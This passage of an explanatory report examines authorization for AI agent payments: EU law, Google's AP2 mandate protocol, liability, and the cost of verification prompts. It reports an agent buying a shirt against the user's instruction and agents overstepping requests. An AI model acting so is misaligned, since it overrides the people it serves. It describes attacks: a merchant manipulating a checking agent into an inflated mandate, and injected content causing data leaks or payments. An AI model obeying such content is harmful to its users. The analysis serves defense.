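A customer can consent to an agent's payments in advance more easily than she can authenticate them in advance. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), her contract with her payment provider can generally let her consent to a series of payments by an agent. But the authentication code still has to match an amount and a payee. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 allows one code for a batch of payments if it is tied to the total and the specified payees. So Maria could approve $90 to one shop and $40 to another before going to bed. She couldn't use this rule to approve "up to $200, wherever it's cheapest", because she doesn't yet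 know which shop she would be paying.

### The new rules in 2026

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reports that the Council of the EU published a final compromise text in April. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. In early November, Parliament had not yet voted on the text, but the chair of its economic committee had said she would recommend accepting it without changes.

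According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news report on the vote, the regulation's measures take effect between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, they will take effect between July and October 2028. Until then, PSD2 applies, and it doesn't define merchant-initiated transactions.

The European Banking Authority does not appear to have issued guidance specific to agents yet. The UK kept the PSD2 authentication requirements after leaving the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

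### How AP2 works

Google released AP2 in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's main idea is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy certain goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

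If Maria is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs the finished checkout, including the items and the price.
2. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, both containing a digest of that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows her the contents and obtains her approval and signature.
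4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details. The provider checks it and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the digest with the checkout it signed and takes the payment.
6. The shop issues a receipt for the checkout, and its payment processor issues a signed one for the payment.

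If Maria will be away, she approves open mandates on the trusted surface before she leaves. These might set a maximum price and a list of permitted shops. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Later, the agent fills the cart and signs the closed mandates itself with its private key. It presents both sets of mandates to the shop and the payment companies, which check that the purchase stays within her limits.

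| Mandate | What it authorizes | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Any cart within stated limits | Not used | User | Shop |
| Closed Checkout | One finished cart | User | Agent | Shop |
| Open Payment | Any payment within stated limits | Not used | User | Credential provider and any card network |
| Closed Payment | One payment of an exact amount | User | Agent | Credential provider and any card network |

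AP2 accepts a "user" signature made with the agent provider's key instead of a key on the user's own device, if the company checking the mandate trusts that provider. Such a signature proves only that the provider vouches for Maria's approval. AP2's main specification also doesn't require the trusted surface to use two factors, so a bank with a legal duty to authenticate Maria has to make sure separately that it does.

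AP2 divides the checks among several roles, but only the shop checks the limits on what the agent may buy, and a dishonest shop has a reason to skip that check. One company may also play several or all of these roles, in which case its checks are not independent.

The AP2 specification currently leaves the transfer of mandates between shopping agents out of scope. If an open mandate is tied to the first agent's key, a second agent cannot use it. A company that splits shopping among several agents must therefore either get new mandates from the user or let the agents share a key. Sharing a key would make it hard to tell afterwards which agent acted.

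### A $200 limit and two purchases

Suppose Maria lets her agent spend up to $200 in total on camping gear while she is on a flight. The agent buys a tent for $120 from one shop and then tries to buy a sleeping bag for $130 from another.

| Purchase | Amount | Provider compares each payment with $200 | Provider keeps a running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | $120 | Approves | Approves, $80 left |
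| Sleeping bag | $130 | Approves, $250 spent | Refuses, only $80 left |

Both payments are below the limit, both signatures are valid, and without the running total Maria spends $50 more than she allowed. The shops can't prevent this, because each one sees only its own sale. The credential provider can, if both payments go through it and it applies this rule:

```
Approve only if
    amount already spent + amount reserved + new amount <= limit
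```

The provider should reserve the $120 before it starts on the next request, and release the money if the purchase fails. Otherwise, when two requests arrive together, it may read the total for both before recording either, find $0 spent each time, and approve both.

Under the AP2 security requirements in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an open mandate may cover several purchases only if it explicitly allows reuse and all its cumulative limits still hold. If Maria's mandate doesn't allow reuse, the provider should refuse the second purchase even if it costs $10.

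AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be unwise to rely on it to obey. A provider's running total also fails if the agent can pay through a second provider. It seems safest for one provider to enforce the whole limit, or for Maria to give each provider its own share of the limit. The €100 cap on small European payments has a similar purpose, since many payments of €30 can add up to a large theft.

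### What a valid signature leaves open

Aviv and colleagues looked for attacks on AP2 that don't require forging anything. One attack starts when a user asks her shopping agent to buy a single camera for no more than $50 while she is away. The agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares each proposed mandate with her request.

An update has changed that agent's instructions so that it accepts deviations that circumstances seem to justify. A dishonest merchant exploits this by claiming in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee, and the checking agent raises no objection. The trusted surface shows the user the $80 limit, explained as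 headroom, and she approves it. After she leaves, the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Every signature in this example is genuine, and the user saw the higher limit. The mandate proves that she authorized a payment of up to $80, but not that she wanted to pay more than $50 or that the agent chose well for her.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce the user's limit. They also recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and warn the user if the money could go to any payee. The trusted surface should also refuse a mandate above the user's limit. This check works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user, because the merchant can corrupt a limit supplied by the agent too.

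Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight as high risk in at least one arrangement of agents and tools. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built one and demonstrated those eight on it. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a real product.

The ratings are also fairly sensitive to judgment. Each rating is the average of an ordinary severity score and a score for features such as autonomy and unpredictability, multiplied by 0.97. Manipulation of the kind in the merchant's catalog gets (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Scoring a single feature "partly present" instead of "fully present" would lower the rating to 6.9. Replaying a mandate has a higher severity score, 8.9, but is rated only 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with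 several, because it depends less on features specific to agents. A provider deciding what to fix first should therefore not rank the running total last.

Aviv and colleagues summarize two studies that found problems in AP2's first version, both before and after signing. In one, malicious content manipulated how a shopping agent ranked products and made it leak user data. In the other, attackers could reuse mandates or attach them to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defenses against replay.

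*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey that draws on 142 works and covers AP2 and several other payment protocols. It describes 12 ways in which a failure in one part of a system can cause harm in another, such as a prompt injection that leads to an unauthorized transfer. It marks some of the 12 as speculative because little direct evidence supports them. The survey concentrates on agents that pay without approval for each transaction, mostly over blockchains, where a mistaken payment is often impossible to reverse. Mistaken card payments are easier to reverse because the customer can dispute them.

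### What the records can settle in a dispute

Defenders of AP2 can reply that a payment system doesn't need to prevent every bad purchase if investigators can establish afterwards who was at fault. During a dispute, an investigator recomputes the checkout digest, checks the mandates against each other and matches the receipts to them. AP2 states that the mandates then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

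The records are useful when someone broke a rule. If the agent paid $250 under a $200 mandate, they show that a company approved a payment it should have refused. They are much less helpful to the user with the $80 camera, because they would show that she agreed to the price, and the merchant could use them against her.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an essay by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The agent's provider records the instruction, the shop records the order and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

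AP2 would probably stop this purchase if everyone followed it, because the user never signed a mandate to buy and the protocol requires the shop to have one. The problem in Luitel's example is a standing permission. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the agent's access token still works whatever she has just told it. Luitel proposes that the provider convert each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "no purchase", and show the user those limits before the agent starts.

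AP2's specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep the records, how investigators obtain them or how to resolve disputes. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. But according to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

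### What banks and card networks do now

When Google launched AP2, agents usually stopped before a purchase unless the user approved it manually, VentureBeat reported. Companies have since begun to test purchases without manual approval, mostly within narrow limits. In Europe, agent payments were still being piloted in March 2026, though some companies hoped to launch them fully that year, according to Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026).

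Daly describes two pilots for businesses. In one, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets the payments company Billtrust recognize an agent before the agent pays an invoice the buyer has approved. In the other, an agent for the Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at J.P. Morgan under a signed mandate. The bank's own agent could carry out a currency trade, refuse it or send it to a person, depending on the mandate.

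Recognizing an agent helps a shop distinguish Maria's shopping agent from a criminal's bot, but it doesn't authenticate Maria, and a genuine agent can still follow instructions hidden in a web page. Brodsky expects agent payments to remain limited to cases a human has already approved until banks build such checks into their payment and anti-fraud systems.

EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is working to provide the missing information about the owner. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a planned framework that would let companies involved in a card payment see what the owner authorized the agent to do. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is continuing work on AP2.

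Some companies keep agents out. Royal Bank of Canada decided in October to block other companies' personal agents from its online banking because of fraud risks, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reports that some online platforms have also restricted agents, while others have changed their fraud and refund procedures to accommodate them. A ban is understandable when a bank can't distinguish a customer's clicks from her agent's, but the same problem makes the ban hard to enforce.

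### Who bears the loss

Under European law, who bears the loss from a payment depends heavily on whether the customer authorized it. If she didn't, her payment provider generally has to refund her, although she may lose that protection through fraud or gross negligence. If the provider failed to require strong authentication, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that treats an agent's purchases as merchant-initiated and approves them without strong authentication therefore takes a financial risk as well as a legal one.

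The new regulation keeps the provider's duty to refund but allows a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. It also treats a payment as unauthorized if a fraudster starts or changes it, according to Linklaters, another law firm. That could cover a payment that an attacker triggers through an agent, though a bank might argue that Maria's own agent started it. Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds or misunderstands its instructions, and expects contracts to address this.

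| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in the EU |
|---|---|
| A thief logs in as Maria and pays | Her bank, though she may owe up to €50 |
| A fraudster changes the payee | Her bank |
| Her agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice | Unsettled, perhaps her bank |
| Her agent spends more than its mandate allows | Unsettled, depends partly on contracts |
| Her agent buys the wrong item within its limits | Maria, unless the shop or the agent's provider refunds her |

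A signed mandate makes the last case easier for the bank to win, because the bank can use it to show that Maria approved the limits. It shouldn't automatically decide the other cases. Under PSD2, a record that someone used a customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment. Similar caution applies to a mandate signed only with the provider's key, or signed by an agent that a stranger had manipulated. If Maria gave her agent the bank password so that it could shop for her, the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent.

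## What does verification cost users, and when should it be required?

A bank that required two factors before every action would prevent some thefts, but its customers would spend time on each check, and some could not pass it at all. People also stop reading requests that arrive too often, so the bank may end up less secure than one that asks only before sensitive actions.

### How long a second factor takes

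Approving a login on a phone usually takes less than ten seconds. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) examines nine months of login records from a computer cluster at the University of California, Irvine, where people enter a password and then press "approve" in the Duo app. The second step took 7.82 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5%. But 4.35% of attempts failed after the person had entered the right password, and about 85% of these failures were timeouts. Of 57 users who answered a survey, 25 had been unable to log in at least once, mostly because they didn't have their phone with them. Nearly all the users were students, many of them in computer science, so a bank's customers would probably be slower.

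Verifying with a code takes longer than approving a push prompt. *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods* (Reese, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for online banking. The Fraud Practice, a fraud consultancy, gives the study's median times as 11.8 seconds for a push prompt, 15.1 for an authenticator-app code and 16.6 for a texted code.

Passkeys look better still, but the main figures come from the industry group that promotes them. According to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), logins with a passkey take 8.5 seconds and succeed 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. The other methods include texted codes, email verification and logging in through a Google or Apple account, so the comparison doesn't show how often any one of them fails. FIDO Alliance also reports that the companies that supplied the data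 had passkeys on only 36% of their accounts, so most of their customers still needed another login method.

There is little evidence on how many customers give up during verification. In FIDO Alliance's *WPD Report 2025 Consumer Password Passkey Trends* (2025), 48% of 1,389 people said they had abandoned an online purchase because they forgot their password. That figure is about the first factor, the password, and it measures how many people have ever abandoned a purchase for this reason, not how many purchases were lost.

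None of these studies covers customers who prove their identity to a support agent. The closest is an older test of automated telephone banking, described in *They brought in the horrible key ring thing!* (2015). The test's 62 participants felt more secure with a second factor but found the service less usable.

### People who can't pass the check

Requiring a texted code can shut out customers who don't own a mobile phone. In 2019, a Santander customer known as Mr B complained that he needed a mobile phone, which he didn't own, to use online banking. An ombudsman provisionally agreed in March 2022 that this was unfair, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3385165*. Santander had pointed out that he could phone its staff instead, but the ombudsman said this didn't count as another way to authenticate because it was a slower way of banking that avoided strong authentication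 altogether.

By then Santander had agreed to email the codes to Mr B. This solves his problem, but email is one of the weaker factors. A card reader would be safer, and the ombudsman's decision lists it among the accepted methods.

Landline codes may not be enough either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3295599*, an ombudsman provisionally found that the lender Vanquis, which offered landline codes, should also provide a method that doesn't need a phone. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, expects firms to cater even for customers who own a mobile but don't want to use it, according to its *Strong Customer Authentication*.

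Blind customers face a different obstacle, because screen readers, which read a page aloud, can garble authentication instructions. In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2026) tested screen readers with 12 authentication methods, transcribed the speech with software and compared the transcripts with the original text. The match was over 74% for ordinary text but below 50% in 22 of 33 combinations of screen reader and authentication method. A garbled instruction is unlikely to help anyone, but no blind users took part, so the study measured how much of the wording survived and not how much a blind person would understand.

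In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for US government services and analyzed 219 Reddit posts. People often had to ask relatives or carers for help with selfies and photographs of documents, which exposed their credentials. Verifying their identity in person was also difficult, and some had to say their Social Security numbers aloud in public.

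A carer who knows Maria's password and holds her phone has both factors. The bank would do better to give the carer a separate login with limited powers, so that its records show who acted and Maria can withdraw the carer's access. A passkey unlocked by fingerprint seems promising for customers who can manage alone. Oommen and Sharma cite a survey in which 325 blind and low-vision people rated fingerprints the most accessible method. No single factor suits everyone, though. *2FA* (2025) recommends sound or touch for people who can't see a screen and visual signals for people who can't hear.

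### Why people stop reading prompts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Attackers exploit it by sending repeated push prompts. These attacks may work because users have very little practice at refusing requests. In the Duo records, only 42 of 1,913 failed second steps were refusals.

Agents can prompt users far more often than login pages do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or make a change. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

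Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated model check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them. People protecting their own savings would presumably do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

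Users also find ways to avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

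Product design encourages both problems. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, some products ask only whether to allow "this action", and many show a raw command that a non-programmer can't judge. The most common set of choices is to allow, refuse or remember the answer. Each remembered "allow" expands the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 products surveyed gave users or administrators a way to narrow those permissions.

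### What a better prompt costs

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then asks to send it. The recipient and file name look fine. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt.

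| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Stating the combined effect may have helped too, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

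Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. Unsafe requests are rare in real use, so people would spend much more extra time reading for each additional one they catch. If 1 request in 1,000 were unsafe, the best prompt would catch about 0.3 more unsafe requests per 1,000 than the short description, and would take 17 seconds longer per request. That is roughly 15 hours of extra reading for each additional unsafe request caught. A detailed prompt is therefore worth showing for a few serious actions but not for everything an agent does.

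### A rule for choosing what to gate

A company should require verification when this condition holds:

```
chance of fraud x loss x share the factor would stop > cost of asking
```

The loss should include what the customer loses, since a company that counts only its own losses will ask for verification too rarely. The cost of asking includes failed checks as well as time. Suppose a check takes 8 seconds and a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, so the time costs about 4 cents. If 4% of genuine customers fail and each failure costs $5 in staff time and annoyance, failures add an average of 20 cents per check. Making the check more reliable would therefore save more than making it faster.

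Suppose Maria has logged in with her password, and the bank must decide whether to ask for a second factor. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Request | Chance of fraud | Loss | Share stopped | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance query | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | 90% | Under $0.01 | $0.24 | No |
| $30 refund | 1 in 100 | $30 | 30% | $0.09 | $0.24 | No |
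| Phone-number change | 1 in 200 | $3,000 | 90% | $13.50 | $6.04 | Yes |

Verification stops only a small share of dishonest refund claims because many come from the account's real owner, who would pass any identity check. It costs more for phone-number changes because people often make them after losing the old phone. The table assumes that 30% of people changing their number can't use their second factor and each need $20 worth of help from staff.

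The result depends on which second factor the bank uses. If fraudsters relay texted codes so successfully that the codes stop only 30% of fraudulent number changes, the loss prevented falls to $4.50, less than the cost of asking. The bank should then use a passkey, or find a cheaper way to help people who have lost their phones, rather than leave phone numbers unprotected.

The chance of fraud also changes as thieves learn which actions are easy to exploit. With these figures, the bank should start requiring verification for $30 refunds when more than about 1 in 37 requests is fraudulent.

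The table leaves out approval fatigue. When an owner has to judge her own agent's requests, the share of harmful requests she stops depends on her attention. If that share fell from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers, each later prompt would prevent less than a third as much loss. A needless prompt about a balance therefore makes a later prompt about the phone number less effective. Fatigue matters less when a stranger makes the request, because a thief without Maria's phone can't answer the prompt. It still matters if the thief can send prompts to her phone, because she might approve one.

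The bank policy in Shi and colleagues' τ-Knowledge benchmark is much cruder. The agent verifies a customer once per conversation, using the same two personal details whether the customer wants to look up a balance or change a phone number. A bank would also have to verify customers wherever the law requires it, regardless of the calculation's result.

### Account control and small amounts

Changing a phone number moves no money, but it can let a thief receive the owner's codes, so the calculation should count everything the thief could then do with them as the potential loss. Adding a passkey or changing a recovery address should be treated the same way. UK payment rules reflect this by requiring strong authentication for any remote action that may imply a risk of payment fraud, unless an exemption applies. The ombudsman in Mr B's case applied these rules to setting up a new payee.

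Small refunds need a running total, as Maria's camping purchases did. When the bank calculates the possible loss, it should count all refunds since the customer's last verification, not just the latest $30. At the rates in the table, a check becomes worthwhile once that total passes $80, so the third $30 refund would trigger one.

A limit on each account won't stop a thief who takes $30 from each of 1,000 accounts. To catch this, the bank also has to track the total across accounts, perhaps by destination or device.

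Software can easily add up dollars, but the combined effect of steps that each look harmless is harder to track. In the auditor example, the software has to track that `report.csv` contains the raw rows. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this kind of tracking, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that ran fell from 43.3% to 5.0% with one agent.

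### Ways to ask less often

**Grouping requests.** The bank could let Maria approve three bills together, with each payee and amount on the screen. People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, although many of them may simply want a different plan. When requests are grouped, users look less closely at each item, and a bad payment is easier to miss in a list of twenty. If they approve a general plan instead of a list of exact actions, they also give up control over the details.

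A **limited standing permission**, like the one for the builder's later invoices, removes routine prompts, but nobody checks payments within the limit, even when the bill is wrong.

People may also hesitate to set such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or blocked each action, and another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The second group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group. The rules didn't reliably save time either.

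Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so their approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. But rules can't settle much in advance if people mostly choose "ask". Having software infer the rules from what people approve would also be unwise. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

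**Delays with notice.** When someone asks to change Maria's phone number, the bank could send a message to the old number and email address, wait three days and cancel the change if she objects. This helps even if a thief has passed the identity check. The delay is hardest on an owner who has just lost her phone and needs the new number today. She may also miss the message while traveling. As with notices of account recovery, the bank shouldn't rely on email alone. The link for objecting should only cancel the change, because if it also logged the reader in, a thief with access to the mailbox could use it to get into the account.

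The bank can shorten the wait for customers who offer stronger proof, such as a passkey they registered long ago. It should keep the full delay for customers who have gone through account recovery, where impersonation is most likely.

**Reversible actions.** A bank can reduce the loss from a mistake, and so the need for a prompt, by holding the first payment to a new payee for a day and letting Maria cancel it. But the builder then has to wait for his money, and a dishonest customer could take delivery of goods and then cancel. Some actions, such as revealing Maria's transactions to a stranger, can't be reversed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action.

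Programming agents often get a similar benefit from a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. They are also little use for a real payment, which has to leave the sandbox to take effect.

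Customers who can't use any of the bank's factors need to reach staff who can identify them another way. Both the customer and the bank spend time and money on this. Distance can also be a barrier. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 US states, more than 10% of older people live over 45 miles from a Social Security office.

A staffed line can also weaken security, because a thief will choose it if its questions are easier to get past than the passkey, as allegedly happened with the calls to Clorox's help desk. Staff systems should therefore enforce the same verification check, and any exception should require a second employee's approval and a notice to the customer. Mr B would have been better served by a factor he could use at home, which would leave the staffed line for customers with no other option.
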